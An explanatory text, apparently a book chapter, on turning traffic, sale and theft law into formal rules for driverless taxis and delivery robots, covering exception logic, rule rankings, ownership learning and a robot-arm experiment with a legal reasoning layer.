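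The planner must also follow this order. In a contract, "deliver by Friday or pay a penalty" often works as a choice, and a company may decide that the penalty is cheaper. Drivers have no such choice between stopping at a red light and clearing the junction promptly afterwards. A planner that treated the two as equivalent ways to comply would run red lights whenever that saved time. The taxi's records should also distinguish permitted crossings from breaches. Crossing because an officer waved is not a breach, but overrunning the line is, even if the taxi then limits the damage by clearing the junction.

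### Rules with "unless"

In 2022 Bev Townsend and colleagues proposed a method for lawyers, ethicists and other experts, who are often not logicians, to write a robot's rules in English. They called these SLEEC rules, for social, legal, ethical, empathetic and cultural. The experts start from general principles and a list of what the robot can do, draft a rule, look for conflicts, and refine the rule until none remain.

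Their standard example is a care-home robot that a resident asks to open the curtains. The robot should open them unless the resident is undressed. If the resident is undressed, it should keep them closed and explain why, unless the resident is also highly distressed, in which case it should open them.

Troquard, De Sanctis and colleagues (2024), in *Social, Legal, Ethical, Empathetic, and Cultural Rules*, worked out how to turn such sentences into classical logic. The word "unless" caused the most trouble. Most people would take "open the curtains unless the resident is undressed" to mean also that the curtains stay closed if the resident is undressed. Troquard and colleagues argue that the sentence only suggests this, because a speaker can add "and if she is undressed, it depends on how distressed she is" without contradiction. "Unless" therefore covers only the case where the exception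 is absent, and "in which case" has to supply the rest. "If A then B, unless C, in which case D" becomes:

(A ∧ ¬C → B) ∧ (A ∧ C → D)

With red for A and officer_waves for C, this gives the same verdicts as r1 and r2. The order of the clauses now determines the priority. Each further exception adds a line that repeats the earlier conditions, so the translation's length grows with the square of the rule's length. A rule with ten exceptions turns into 11 lines containing 76 conditions. A program writes these lines, so the engineer no longer has to edit the copies by hand. But an exception that applies to the whole traffic code, like the Dutch one for officials, would still have to appear in every rule.

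The classical version also needs more information. If the taxi has no data on whether an officer is present, neither half of the formula applies and no duty follows. Troquard and colleagues also wrote the curtain rule in two logic programming languages, which treat a missing fact as false. In the care home this favours privacy, because a resident counts as undressed until the robot has evidence of clothes.

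Troquard and colleagues proved that deciding whether a duty follows from a set of SLEEC rules is coNP-complete, so the running time of every known method may grow exponentially in the worst case. This holds even if every condition and every duty is a single predicate or its negation. The problem can be solved quickly if every condition is a negated predicate and every duty is a plain one. A rule set that used red in one condition and ¬red in another would not meet this restriction.

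The worst case may be rare in practice. In *Towards Efficient Norm-Aware Robots' Decision Making Using Datalog*, Mirani, Raimondi and Troquard kept observations and duties strictly separate and left out time limits. On a laptop, their program worked out the curtain duties for a million residents and ten million rooms in about 12 seconds. Adding rules slowed it much more than adding facts. In a second test, software chose a charity for a donor under a rule with one exception per charity, which took just under 15 minutes with up to 1,000 exceptions. No traffic rule has anywhere near that many exceptions, so this delay matters less for a taxi. Leaving out time is a more serious limitation because the amber rule depends on it.

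The two papers also give the same sentence pattern different meanings, although Troquard is an author of both. In the 2024 translation by Troquard and colleagues, each exception qualifies the one before it. In the version by Mirani and colleagues, the last exception that is true wins, even if the earlier ones are false. Mirani and colleagues extended the curtain rule with a final exception for residents who are in a different room from the window. If a dressed, calm resident asks from the corridor, the robot opens the curtains under the first reading, because the resident is dressed and the later exceptions therefore don't apply. Under the second reading, it keeps them closed. The experts who write the rule need to know which reading the program uses, because the English wording fits both.

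Both translations also represent "must open" and "must not open" as separate statements, which can both be true at once unless someone adds that they exclude each other. It is therefore worth checking the rules for contradictions before they go into a robot. Getir Yaman and colleagues (2025) built a tool that checks for conflicting and redundant SLEEC rules and returns the results to the experts for revision. It tests a model of the robot against the rules only after this step.

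### Choosing the smallest violation

An exception removes a duty, but sometimes two duties both apply and the robot cannot satisfy both. Andrea Censi and colleagues proposed *rulebooks* for such conflicts in 2019. A rulebook ranks the rules and scores how badly each possible movement violates each one. *Minimum-violation planning* then selects the movement that violates the highest-ranked rule least, breaks ties using the next rule, and so on down the ranking.

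Suppose a van has broken down in the taxi's lane, and a solid line that drivers may not cross runs down the middle of the road. The rulebook ranks avoiding collisions first, staying behind the solid line second and not holding up traffic third. The planner has four options:

| Option | Collision | Distance over the line | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squeeze past inside the lane | clips the van's mirror | 0 m | 5 s |
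| Pass closely | none | 0.9 m | 8 s |
| Pass widely | none | 1.6 m | 8 s |
| Wait for the tow truck | none | 0 m | 40 min |

The first rule eliminates squeezing past. Under the second, waiting ranks above the two remaining ways of passing, so the planner chooses it without comparing delays, and the taxi sits behind the van for 40 minutes. If the engineer swaps the second and third rules, the two passing options tie on delay, and the planner chooses the close pass because it crosses the line by less.

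If a planner strictly ranks staying within the line above avoiding delay, it will accept any delay rather than cross by one centimetre. A planner can instead add up penalties, so that a long enough delay justifies crossing. But if collisions are in the same sum, a long enough delay could also justify a small risk of hitting someone. A sensible compromise is to rank avoiding collisions strictly above everything else and use penalties only for the rules below it.

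Engineers can also treat the broken-down van as an exception. Manas and Paschke, in *Legal Compliance Checking of Autonomous Driving with Formalized Traffic Rule Exceptions*, used formalised exceptions to check a car's behaviour. The survey by Manas and colleagues describes their approach as a base rule, such as not crossing a solid line, with layers of exceptions above it, such as passing a stalled vehicle with caution. The taxi may make the same movement under an exception as under a ranking, but only the exception makes that movement lawful. Under a ranking, the taxi has still broken the law, though by as little as it could, and may have to answer for that. Engineers should therefore apply exceptions first wherever the law recognises them, and use the ranking only for the conflicts that remain.

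According to the survey, Censi and colleagues placed ethical rules such as not harming pedestrians above traffic law, and cultural conventions such as zipper merging below it. In Germany, however, the zipper merge is a statutory duty, so the rulebook has to change when the same car crosses the border. Xiao and colleagues later required every pair of rules to be either ranked or equal, so that the planner has no pairs whose relative priority is undefined.

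### What Prakken thought logic could do

Prakken was optimistic about the structure of traffic law, although *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* (2022) cites his study on the difficulty of the problem. He found the Dutch rules fairly short, stable and precise, because road users have to coordinate quickly. The rules also resolve most conflicts: temporary signs override permanent ones, the lowest of several conflicting speed limits applies, and traffic lights override signs about who gives way. The courts sometimes filled gaps in the legislation. In 2002 the Dutch Supreme Court held that a driver's duty to give way to everyone else during a special manoeuvre, such as reversing or changing lanes, overrides the other priority rules. Prakken concluded that existing logics could represent all of this.

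He was much less confident about applying the rules to a street. Dutch drivers may not cut through a funeral procession, so a self-driving car has to recognise one. They also may not cause danger or impede traffic, and this general prohibition works as an unwritten exception to every specific rule. A logic can give it top priority but can't determine what counts as danger. Driving slowly for safety can also be unlawful if it blocks traffic. Californian police once stopped a Google car that was doing 24 mph in a 35 mph zone with a queue behind it, because Google had capped its speed for safety.

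Prakken considered three ways to build a car that complies with the law: designing it so that violations are impossible, letting it reason about the law as it drives, or training it on examples. He argued that all three need a formal version of the law, because even a trained car has to be tested against one. Past court cases would not help much with the vague terms, because they were too few and inconsistent. He suggested that industry, government and perhaps insurers agree on standards. A car can follow a policy that reliably stays within the meaning of "as far right as possible" without having a full definition of the phrase.

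Bhuiyan, Governatori and colleagues (2022) studied vague terms in the overtaking rules of Queensland, Australia, such as "clear view" and "safely overtake". They accept that a car can hardly follow such terms without further interpretation. They therefore identify in advance which rules and expressions need interpreting, have people interpret them, and write the result in defeasible deontic logic. A structured description of the car and its surroundings provides the facts. *Advising Autonomous Cars about the Rules of the Road* describes a test of one such system. Bhuiyan simulated overtaking situations, asked the system whether it was safe to overtake, and had domain experts interpret the simulations.

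In an evaluation published in 2024, the group ran 40 experiments on eight realistic traffic scenarios and judged the framework promising. The test was small, and the group had designed both the test and the system. It supports the claim that defeasible rules can handle exceptions once people have fixed the meaning of vague terms, but it is weak evidence against Prakken's main worry, which was about situations nobody had interpreted beforehand.

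### Who ranks the rules, and what nobody listed

Someone has to decide which of two conflicting duties takes priority. The legislature has decided in the case of the police officer, and a court has decided for Dutch lane changes. In the case of the broken-down van, the manufacturer may have to decide, and it has a commercial interest in keeping its vehicles moving. Unless the law allowed drivers to pass the van, ranking the avoidance of delay above the rule against crossing the solid line would be hard to reconcile with California's compliance certificate, which excuses departures only for safety.

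Priorities also order only the rules that someone has written. Suppose cars have crashed at the junction, no police have arrived, and a passer-by in ordinary clothes waves the taxi through the red light and around the wreck. The predicate officer_waves is false, so r1 applies and the taxi stays, perhaps in the path of an ambulance. The engineer could add a rule for helpful passers-by, but then anyone could wave taxis through red lights as a prank.

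Legal systems allow for such cases through broad principles. Under Dutch law, safely driving through a red light to get an injured person to hospital may be lawful if it is necessary to protect a legitimate interest. An engineer can easily write necessity ⇒ P(cross) and rank it above r1, but the priority relation does not help determine when necessity is true. That requires judging the injury, the traffic and the alternatives.

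## Paying for goods: what a robot must establish before it takes something away

The law of sale and the law of theft determine whether the delivery robot may carry the kettle out of the shop. When a machine does the buying, the rules on contracts that computers make also apply.

### The duty to pay

Section 27 of the United Kingdom's *Sale of Goods Act 1979* requires the seller to deliver the goods and the buyer to accept and pay for them, as their contract provides. The American rule is almost the same. Section 2-301 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model statute on commercial dealings that US states enact for themselves, obliges the buyer to accept and pay in accordance with the contract (New York State Senate, *General Obligations of Parties*, 2014).

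Neither rule fixes the price, the time or the method of payment. An engineer can apply one stop-line rule at every British junction, but the terms of payment can change from one shop to the next. Unless the parties agree otherwise, section 28 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979* makes payment and delivery "concurrent conditions", so each party must be ready to perform when the other does. The American drafters had the same link in mind when they chose the word "obligation" over "duty". Their comment, reprinted in PocketLaw's *General obligations of parties*, explains that delivery and payment can also be conditions.

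A buyer who simply fails to pay has broken a contract, and the seller can sue for the price. Theft requires more.

### Why a robot answers only for outward acts

Section 1 of the Theft Act 1968, reproduced in *Definition of "theft"* (2013), defines theft by three elements: a person appropriates something that belongs to someone else, does so dishonestly, and means to deprive them of it for good. Appropriating property means assuming the rights of an owner over it, and taking it off the premises is only one way to do that.

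Dishonesty and intention are states of mind. *Theft Act Offences*, the Crown Prosecution Service's guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, describes a two-stage test for dishonesty. The court first asks what the defendant actually knew or believed, and then whether the conduct was dishonest by the standards of ordinary decent people. Under the 1968 Act, a person is also not dishonest if they hold certain beliefs, such as that the owner would consent. Being willing to pay does not by itself make a taking honest.

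Section 3 of the *Theft Act 1978* creates a separate offence for someone who knows that payment on the spot is required or expected and dishonestly makes off without paying, intending to avoid payment. The maximum sentence is two years, compared with seven for theft.

No court would treat a robot's variable called believes_owner_consents as an honest belief, so the specification can cover only outward acts, such as which item the robot took through which door and what had happened beforehand. The specification is therefore sometimes stricter than the criminal law. A robot that leaves with an unpaid kettle has broken its specification, even though a shopper who did the same absent-mindedly would not be a thief.

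Defining the duty by outward acts also makes the specification narrower. A person can commit theft in the aisle by slipping a kettle into her bag, intending not to pay, while an honest shopper makes the same movement and then goes to the till. A rule about outward acts can separate them only where their behaviour differs, which is usually at the exit.

### When the robot does the buying

The customer in the original errand bought the kettle through a website, so the contract existed before the robot set off. If she tells the robot to buy a kettle, it chooses one at the shelf and uses a self-checkout. The Massachusetts General Court's *Automated transactions; contracts* provides that the electronic agents of two parties can form a contract even if no individual knew of or reviewed what they did. The section comes from the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which US states have widely adopted,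 according to Proskauer's *Contract Law in the Age of Agentic AI*. New York has its own statute.

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) offers countries a similar text, the Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024), which has no force until a country enacts it. Between the parties to a contract, it attributes an automated system's action according to whatever procedure they have agreed. If they have agreed none, it attributes the action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, and an unexpected outcome alone does not change this. So if a customer's robot buys twelve kettles instead of one, the starting position is that she has bought twelve.

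An optional article bars the shop from relying on the purchase if the customer could not reasonably have expected it and the shop knew, or should have known, that she did not expect it. An order for twelve identical kettles to a private address might well meet this test, but an order for two probably would not.

UNCITRAL noted in a draft guide that it can be hard to trace an AI system's output to the will of a particular party. Attributing the action to the user avoids the need to do so. In the published guide's remarks on the definitions, UNCITRAL also explains that the drafters left out the word "autonomous" to avoid implying that such systems have a will of their own. An "action" can include a physical change made by a connected device, such as an actuator that opens a pipeline valve. A gripper that lifts goods off a shelf could plausibly count too.

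### A first formula

The *principal* is the person for whom the robot acts, here the customer. A first version of the payment duty allows the robot to leave with an item if somebody has paid for it, if it belongs to the principal, or if somebody has given it to the robot:

G(leaves(i) → (once paid(i) ∨ owned(i, p) ∨ once given(i)))

Here `i` is any item and `p` is the principal. The operator `once` means "now or at some earlier moment". Like `cross` at the stop line, `leaves(i)` is true only for an instant, when the robot carries the item through the exit.

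The "once" operator causes a problem with refunds. If a customer pays for a kettle and then gets her money back, "once paid" remains true, and a robot that has no record of the refund may still collect the kettle. The program must check whether the payment still stands when the robot leaves.

The letter i also has to stand for one physical object. An ordinary barcode identifies a model of kettle, so a program that stores paid(barcode) would let the robot leave with two kettles after paying for one. For identical goods, the program has to count the items paid for and the items taken. If the receipt covers three kettles and the robot has already carried out two, it may take only one more.

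Seven everyday situations expose further problems:

| Situation | Verdict of the first formula | Position in law |
|---|---|---|
| Free sample | may leave | lawful within the limits of the offer |
| Restaurant bill | may leave | must pay first |
| Running tab | depends on who owns the goods | may leave and pay later |
| Order paid online | may take any matching kettle | may take the one supplied for the order |
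| Failed card terminal | none while payment is uncertain | may leave only if payment succeeded or the shop agrees |
| Mispriced item | may leave | depends on the contract and the buyer's knowledge |
| Item dropped into the bag | breach | no theft unless somebody dishonestly keeps it |

### Gifts, bills and credit

A *free sample* involves no sale, because section 2 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979* defines a sale as a transfer of goods for money. The predicate given(i) covers free samples only if it has limits. A tray of cheese cubes with a "please try one" sign is an offer of one cube to each shopper, and probably not an offer to a machine that collects food for resale. A human who misreads the sign can claim an honest belief that the shop would not mind. The robot needs a record of what the shop offered, to whom and in what quantity.

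The formula has a more serious fault when applied to a *restaurant bill*. Suppose a robot assistant accompanies a diner and handles her payments. It carries nothing out after the meal, so leaves(i) is never true and the formula never requires it to pay. A related problem arises when a driverless taxi fills up at a petrol station. The fuel may belong to the taxi's owner once it is in the tank, in which case owned(i, p) is true and the formula lets the taxi drive off without paying.

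English law once had much the same gap. According to the CPS, a customer who decided not to pay only after eating the meal or filling the tank did not commit theft, because by then the property no longer belonged to another. Parliament created the offence of making off without payment to close it. The engineer can make the same repair by adding a rule about bills:

G(exits → ¬due_now(b))

The robot must not leave the premises while any bill is due for payment on the spot. Whether payment is due (the predicate due_now) also depends on what the supplier has done. In *R v Wilkinson* (2018), a taxi driver took a passenger back to where he had picked her up instead of to her home. The Court of Appeal held that she did not yet have to pay, because he had not provided the service she had asked for. A robot that pays as soon as it receives a bill may therefore pay for a meal that was not served.

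A robot can also go wrong by assuming that it may take anything its principal owns. In *R v Turner* (1971), a man took his own car from the garage that had repaired it, without paying, and was convicted of stealing it. Under the law of theft, the car "belonged to another" because the garage had possession or control of it. If the kettle is at a repair desk, the robot must wait until the staff hand it over, even though the customer owns it.

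A *running tab* changes when payment is due. The CPS guidance cites *R v Vincent* (2001), in which the court held that a creditor who agrees to wait no longer requires payment on the spot. So due_now(b) becomes false, and a duty with a deadline takes its place:

G(credit(b) → F[0,30 days] settled(b))

The 30 days stand for whatever period the parties agree, and a compensation clause can add interest for late payment. But *Vincent* also held that a customer who tricks the creditor into agreeing to later payment does not commit the offence, although the customer may be guilty of fraud. A robot that gave a false address to open a tab would satisfy both formulas, so the specification needs a separate prohibition on false statements.

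Only the shop can give a robot permission to pay later. In England, a customer who leaves intending to pay later does not commit the offence of making off without payment, because *R v Allen* (1984) held that the offence requires an intention never to pay. Ireland's *Criminal Justice (Theft and Fraud Offences) Act 2001* (Revised Acts) requires an intention to avoid "payment on the spot", so on its wording a customer who means to pay tomorrow could commit the Irish offence. A robot that stays until it has paid or the shop has agreed to later payment does not need a separate rule for each country.

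### Orders, faults and accidents

With the *order paid online*, the robot has proof of payment before it arrives, but it cannot yet link that payment to a particular box. Under section 16 of the *Sale of Goods Act 1979*, goods must be "ascertained", meaning that the parties must know which goods they are. Until then, the customer has bought a kettle of a certain model, but not any particular kettle on the shelf. If the robot takes one from the shelf while an assistant packs another, the shop loses a kettle even though the order number is genuine. The specification needs a predicate such as assigned(item, order), which becomes true when the shop chooses the box.

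When a card terminal fails, the robot can't tell whether the bank declined the payment or approved it before the connection dropped. If the program records every unconfirmed payment as unpaid, the robot may pay twice, and if it records the attempt as a payment, the robot may leave with goods nobody has paid for. The program therefore needs a third value, "unknown", which stops the robot from leaving and makes it check the original transaction before trying to pay again. If the check also fails, a shop assistant can take the customer's details and let her pay later, which makes the purchase a tab.

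For the *mispriced item*, the amount paid matters. Suppose a £30 kettle scans at £3, and the robot pays £3. The receipt shows full payment, and paid(i) is true. But *Definition of “theft”* sets out that section 5 of the Theft Act covers property that someone gets by another's mistake and has an obligation to restore. Whether that obligation exists depends on the contract and the circumstances. Under the optional article of UNCITRAL's Model Law, a buyer could not rely on a price from the shop's automated system if the shop could not reasonably have expected that price and the buyer knew or should have known this.

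A human shopper may notice that £3 is an absurd price for a kettle, but a robot that only compares the amount charged with the amount paid will not. An engineer can store the usual price and make the robot ask a shop assistant when the till charges less than, say, half of it. This will also stop the robot at every clearance sale, but only for a short conversation. Checking for unusually high prices is useful too, because a robot that pays £300 for the same kettle meets its duty to the shop but fails its customer.

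Finally, another shopper may knock a packet of batteries into the robot's open bag. The formula becomes false when the robot leaves, although nobody has stolen anything. A person in this position could still commit theft later, because under section 3 of the 1968 Act, someone who comes by property innocently appropriates it if they later keep it as an owner. This is theft if they also act dishonestly and with the required intention.

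The case shows that the robot must check the contents of the bag as well as its own actions. A scale can help, because if the kettle's box weighs 1,200 g and the bag's contents weigh 1,250 g, something else is inside. The robot can then look in the bag before it reaches the door. If it discovers the batteries only after it has left, the duty to return applies.

### One rule about release

After these repairs, payment, gifts and credit all do the same work at the exit. Each is a reason for the shop to let a particular item go. An engineer can therefore replace them with one predicate:

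G(leaves(i) → (released(i) ∨ (owned(i, p) ∧ ¬in_custody(i))))

released(i) is true while the shop's records or an authorised employee allow item i to leave with this robot. The second half of the rule covers items the shop never took charge of, such as a customer's own umbrella that the robot carried in. The rule about bills is separate because it must cover meals and fuel.

This version moves most of the legal judgement to the shop, which knows its own prices and credit terms. It also exposes the robot to the shop's mistakes. If the till fails to release the kettle after the customer has bought it, the robot has to wait. That is annoying, but easier to put right than a wrongful removal.

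Release is not a complete defence in law. The CPS cites a 1971 case in which a tourist who spoke little English let a taxi driver take money from his wallet, and the driver took far more than the fare. The driver was guilty of theft despite the permission. This is another reason to prohibit a robot from obtaining a release by deception, and to keep a record of what it told the shop.

### Facts that no camera shows

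Philosophers, following John Searle, call facts such as payment and ownership *institutional facts*. They hold because people follow rules about what certain acts and records count as. Tapping a card pays for a kettle, without physically changing the kettle, because the bank and the shop treat the resulting entry as payment.

The duty to stop at a red light also exists only because of an institution, traffic law, but the law ties that duty to a visible colour, which a camera can detect. Shops sometimes try to make payment visible in the same way, with "paid" stickers. A sticker is useful evidence of payment, but anyone can move it from one box to another.

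Better vision would not solve the problem, and ordinary vision is not good enough even for the part that cameras can do. Suppose a system recognises each item correctly 99% of the time, and its errors are independent. The probability that it gets a whole 20-item basket right is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82

If a robot recognises each item correctly 99% of the time and its errors are independent, it makes at least one mistake in nearly one 20-item basket out of five. With 50 items, it gets only about 61% of baskets entirely right. To get 99% of 20-item baskets right, it would need to recognise each item about 99.95% of the time. Real errors tend to cluster, for example when two sizes of the same product have similar packaging, so the true figures could be better or worse. Even perfect recognition would establish only what is in the basket.

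The robot therefore has to get paid(i), the fact that item i has been paid for, from the shop's ledger or a receipt. A till scan links the object in front of the scanner to a line in that record, but only at the moment of the scan, so the robot has to keep track of the object afterwards. If it puts a boxed kettle down beside an identical one and picks up the wrong box, the receipt is still correct but does not apply to the kettle it is carrying.

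Records can also mislead a robot. A photograph of a receipt can be forged, or it can show a genuine receipt that someone has already used to collect the goods. Querying the shop's system directly is safer if the system marks each item as collected and reports refunds promptly. If the network is down, the robot has the same problem as with the failed terminal and should wait.

### Learning who owns what

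Unlike the goods in a shop, the mugs in an office kitchen aren't listed in a ledger, so a robot that clears tables there has to work out who owns them from what people do and tell it. *That’s Mine! Learning Ownership Relations and Norms for Robots* (Tan, Brawer and Scassellati, 2019) describes a system that does this on Baxter, a two-armed research robot.

Their starting point was a remark such as "Don't, that's Casey's!" It contains a claim about ownership, a ban on touching this mug, and a hint of a general rule about other people's belongings. The system stores each kind of information separately. It keeps a probability that each person owns each object, a list of permissions for particular objects, and general rules such as

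forbid trash if ownedBy any

Under this rule, the robot must not throw away anything that anyone owns. If the robot is 75% sure that someone owns a wallet, the prohibition on throwing it away has a certainty of 0.75. The robot obeys the prohibition if that certainty exceeds a threshold the user chooses.

The system learns rules from corrections. When someone forbids an action on an object, it looks for a rule that covers the new case without covering too many actions that people have allowed. When someone allows an action that a rule forbids, it narrows the rule. People can also state a rule directly. The system guesses who owns an unclaimed object from the object's position and colour and from how recently each person handled it.

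It can also reason backwards from a ban to an owner, using Bayes' rule:

P(owned | forbidden) = P(forbidden | owned) × P(owned) / P(forbidden)

Suppose a robot's only rule protects owned objects, and it is 30% sure that a mug belongs to Casey, the only person it knows of. The probability that throwing the mug away is forbidden is then also 0.3. If someone forbids it, the updated probability that Casey owns the mug is 1 × 0.3 / 0.3 = 1, so the robot concludes that the mug is Casey's. If a second rule protects everything in a certain area, and the robot is 50% sure that the mug is inside it, the probability that throwing the mug away is forbidden rises to 0.65. The same correction then makes the robot only about 46% sure that Casey owns the mug. The accuracy of the inference therefore depends on which possible reasons the robot considers. A shop assistant who tells a robot to leave a kettle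 alone may mean that it is unpaid, faulty or reserved for someone else.

Tan and colleagues tested the system in a simulation with 20 coloured blocks and three people. Each person owned five blocks, and the other five had no owner. The robot had to learn three rules: not to throw away owned blocks, not to pick up one particular person's blocks, and not to collect red blocks. The table gives the average accuracy of the learned rules over 100 trials. In the uncertain condition, the robot was only 40% to 80% certain who owned each block.

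| Share of blocks with permissions given | Ownership certain | Ownership uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| All | 99.5% | 88.9% |
| Half | 94.5% | 84.2% |
| A quarter | 78.7% | 76.1% |

A robot that assumed everything was allowed would score 58.3%, so the system learned something useful even from a quarter of the permissions. But the rules it learned from so few examples often differed in meaning from the real ones, so although they fitted the blocks on the table, they could have failed on others.

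The system predicted the owners of half the blocks from information about the other half with about 90% accuracy, but this overstates how well it did. Each person owned only a quarter of the blocks, so if the score counts every pairing of a block with a person, answering "not the owner" every time would earn 75%. The F1 score, which gives no credit for correctly identifying non-owners, was 0.757 on a scale from 0 to 1.

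In a further test, the robot had to clear all 20 blocks while a simulated instructor corrected each mistake. It averaged 6.3 mistakes both when collecting the blocks and when throwing them away. A robot that assumed everything was allowed averaged 8.75 when collecting them and 15 when throwing them away. Learning by correction is reasonable for blocks, but in a shop some of those mistakes would mean taking goods out without paying for them.

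Several of the design choices would have to change for a shop. The system allows any action that no rule forbids, whereas a robot in a shop should leave each item in place until the shop releases that item. The simulation also put each person's blocks close together, which helped the system guess who owned them, but in a shop a kettle that a customer has paid for can stand next to an unsold one.

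The system also accepts claims of ownership too easily. In a video demonstration, the real Baxter refused a second user's order to throw away an object that it thought belonged to the first, but obeyed once the second user claimed to be the sole owner. A shoplifter could exploit this by claiming to own a kettle they hadn't paid for.

Tan and colleagues acknowledge that their system cannot learn rules involving time, such as those on borrowing, or represent the rights and duties that make up ownership. A robot needs both abilities to handle payment, because paying for an object changes what the robot may do with it. Only the video in the evaluation used a physical robot, and the experiment had no prices, tills or receipts. *Systems Challenges for Trustworthy Embodied Systems* (Rueß, 2022) still listed payment systems among the open questions for a retail network run by autonomous services,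 but it discussed possible designs without testing them.

The ownership figures are therefore much weaker evidence about shopping than the recorded drives are about traffic. Esterle's team could run its formulas on the movements of real vehicles because the recordings included their positions and speeds. A comparable test of the payment rule would need footage of real shop visits, matched item by item with the shop's sales records. It would also need to include refunds, failed payments and misplaced goods, because a robot could do well on ordinary purchases just by learning to go to the till before the door.

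## From a legal conclusion to a robot's movement

Legal reasoning ends in a conclusion such as O(¬cross), but a car's controls need a braking force and a steering angle. A program therefore has to work out which movements would break the duty before the car makes any of them. One way is to predict where each candidate movement would leave the car and apply the rules to the prediction. For a driverless taxi at a red light, the steps are:

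| Step | At the stop line | What can go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor data | a camera records the signal | low sun washes out the lamp |
| Predicted next state | this movement would leave the taxi 1 m past the line | the road is wet and the taxi slides further |
| Predicates | red and cross would both be true | the program reads the signal for another lane |
| Legal reasoning | the taxi must not cross | an exception or a priority is missing |
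| Constraint on the planner | discard the movement | the constraint tests the wrong part of the taxi |
| Action | the taxi brakes | the brakes respond late |

An error in one row can cause a breach even if everything in the other rows works.

### A robot arm with a legal layer

Waldner, Kantaros and colleagues (2026), in *Legislating World-Model-Based Planning with Legal Reasoning*, built the whole chain in simulation and measured where it failed. A robot arm pushes a 9 cm cube across a 3 × 3 grid of cells, each 13.3 cm wide. The centre cell is off limits. In each task, the cube starts in one of the eight outer cells and the goal is the opposite one, so the shortest route always runs through the forbidden cell.

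A coloured sign controls an exception. When the sign is yellow, the arm must first push the cube into one of two checkpoint cells. If the cube has stayed out of the centre until then, the sign turns green and the cube may pass through the centre. Otherwise the sign turns red and the arm must stop moving. Under another rule, a cube that is in the centre unlawfully must move to the nearest legal cell. The team wrote these rules in defeasible deontic logic, with priorities and the compensation operator ⊗.

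The program receives a camera image and the arm's joint readings, but not the cube's position. A *world model*, a network trained to predict what happens next, uses the image and a possible push to predict the result in an internal numerical code. Small extra networks, called *probes*, convert this code into the cube's position and the sign's colour, which the legal rules use as facts. The planner builds a tree of possible pushes, up to three in a row. It picks a branch, carries out only the first push and then plans again.

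Waldner and colleagues compared three agents that differed only in what the planner did with the legal verdict. The first ignored it. The second, the law-following agent, discarded every push that it predicted would put the cube somewhere illegal. The third added a penalty for each forbidden push, equivalent to 6.7 cm of distance from the goal, so it broke the rule whenever doing so gained more than that. Each agent ran 400 episodes, with 50 variations of each task.

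| Agent | Reached the goal | Obeyed the centre-cell prohibition |
|---|---|---|
| Ignores the rules | 99.8% | 11.3% |
| Pays a penalty | 95.8% | 44.8% |
| Discards forbidden pushes | 66.2% | 65.5% |

The last column covers only that prohibition. Under the full set of rules, the law-following agent complied in 64.7% of episodes, about six times as often as the agent that ignored the rules. The law-following agent's success rate is low largely because of its own breaches. A breach turns the sign red, and the agent obeys the red sign by stopping short of the goal. The penalty agent nearly always reached the goal but entered the centre unlawfully in more than half of its episodes, as one would expect of a planner that can accept a penalty instead of fulfilling a duty.

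The law-following agent did respond to the sign. When the centre was forbidden, it moved the cube there in 7.4% of the decisions where it could have, compared with 53.5% when the sign was green.

In a second experiment, midway through each episode, the team added a rule ordering the cube back to its starting cell and switched the sign so that any green permission lapsed. The cube was in the centre when this happened in 152 of the 400 episodes, and in 112 of those it had been there lawfully until then. Under the duty to leave, it reached a legal cell by the next step in 114 of the 152 episodes. A delivery robot would face something similar if a shop withdrew its release of a kettle while the robot was in the doorway.

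The experiment ran in a simulator, with one cube that could not rotate and essentially one prohibition. The planner took 12.5 seconds for each push, and a car at 50 km/h travels about 174 m in that time. The legal reasoning took only 16.6 milliseconds per decision, or 23 cm of travel. This planner is therefore too slow for a moving vehicle, but the experiment gives no reason to think that the legal reasoning is, at least with a dozen or so rules.

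### When the facts are wrong

The classic problem in turning law into code is *isomorphism*, making the encoding match the legal text. Waldner and colleagues argue that a robot adds two more possible mismatches. One, which they call the *grounding isomorphism gap*, is between the world and the predicates.

When the law-following agent received the simulator's true positions instead of the probes' readings, with the same rules, planner and scenarios, compliance rose from 64.7% to 93%. Perception and prediction errors therefore account for about 28 percentage points of the failure rate. The other 7% of episodes failed even with perfect information, so the planner or the cramped grid must have caused those failures.

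This result is unsurprising given the size of the errors. A 9 cm cube in the middle of a 13.3 cm cell has about 2.2 cm to spare on each side. The predicted position was off by 3.1 cm on average, enough to put an edge of the cube over the boundary if the error was in the wrong direction. The error was at least 6.7 cm for one push in ten, and at least 19 cm, more than the width of a cell, for one in a hundred.

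A safety margin recovered most of the loss. When the planner treated the cube as if it extended 4 cm further, compliance rose to 88.7%, and the agent also reached its goal more often. The margin cannot be much larger, because the lane between the centre cell and the edge of the grid is 13.3 cm wide, which leaves 4.3 cm beside the cube. A 5 cm margin would block every lawful route round the centre. A 4 cm margin is also too small to cover a 19 cm error. For errors that large, Waldner and colleagues suggest conformal prediction, a statistical method that uses a record of past errors to set a range that contains the true value at a chosen rate.

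False facts can also make a robot act on duties it does not have. The law-following agent concluded 129 times that it had a duty to leave the centre cell, but in 68 of those cases the cube was not in the centre. This wasted some pushes on the grid, but a similar error could be much worse on a road. Suppose a taxi is waiting correctly behind the line at a red light, but its software places it two metres further forward, in the junction. Under the rule red ⇒ O(¬cross ⊗ clear_junction), it must then clear the junction, so it drives through the red light to repair a breach that never happened. A margin would make this more likely if the program also used it to decide whether a breach had occurred. It is safer to apply the margin only to the prohibition and to require good evidence of a breach before starting a repair.

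Grounding errors also occur with real vehicles. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped for a school bus that was loading pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the US National Transportation Safety Board, reports that the car then sent a remote assistant the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant, a person in Michigan, wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus even though Waymo's software had the right rule and had queried the right predicate.

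A month earlier, Waymo had filed a recall over cars that, when stopped or stopping for a school bus, could proceed before the bus had switched off its lights or folded in its stop arm (the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084*, 2025). In November 2026 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator, opened an inquiry into whether Waymo's software update had worked, because most of the incidents under examination came after it (The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*). Waymo replied that it had received no citations since March. The update may well have fixed some software faults, but no change to the rule about buses would have prevented the breach of 12 January, because the car acted on a person's mistaken answer.

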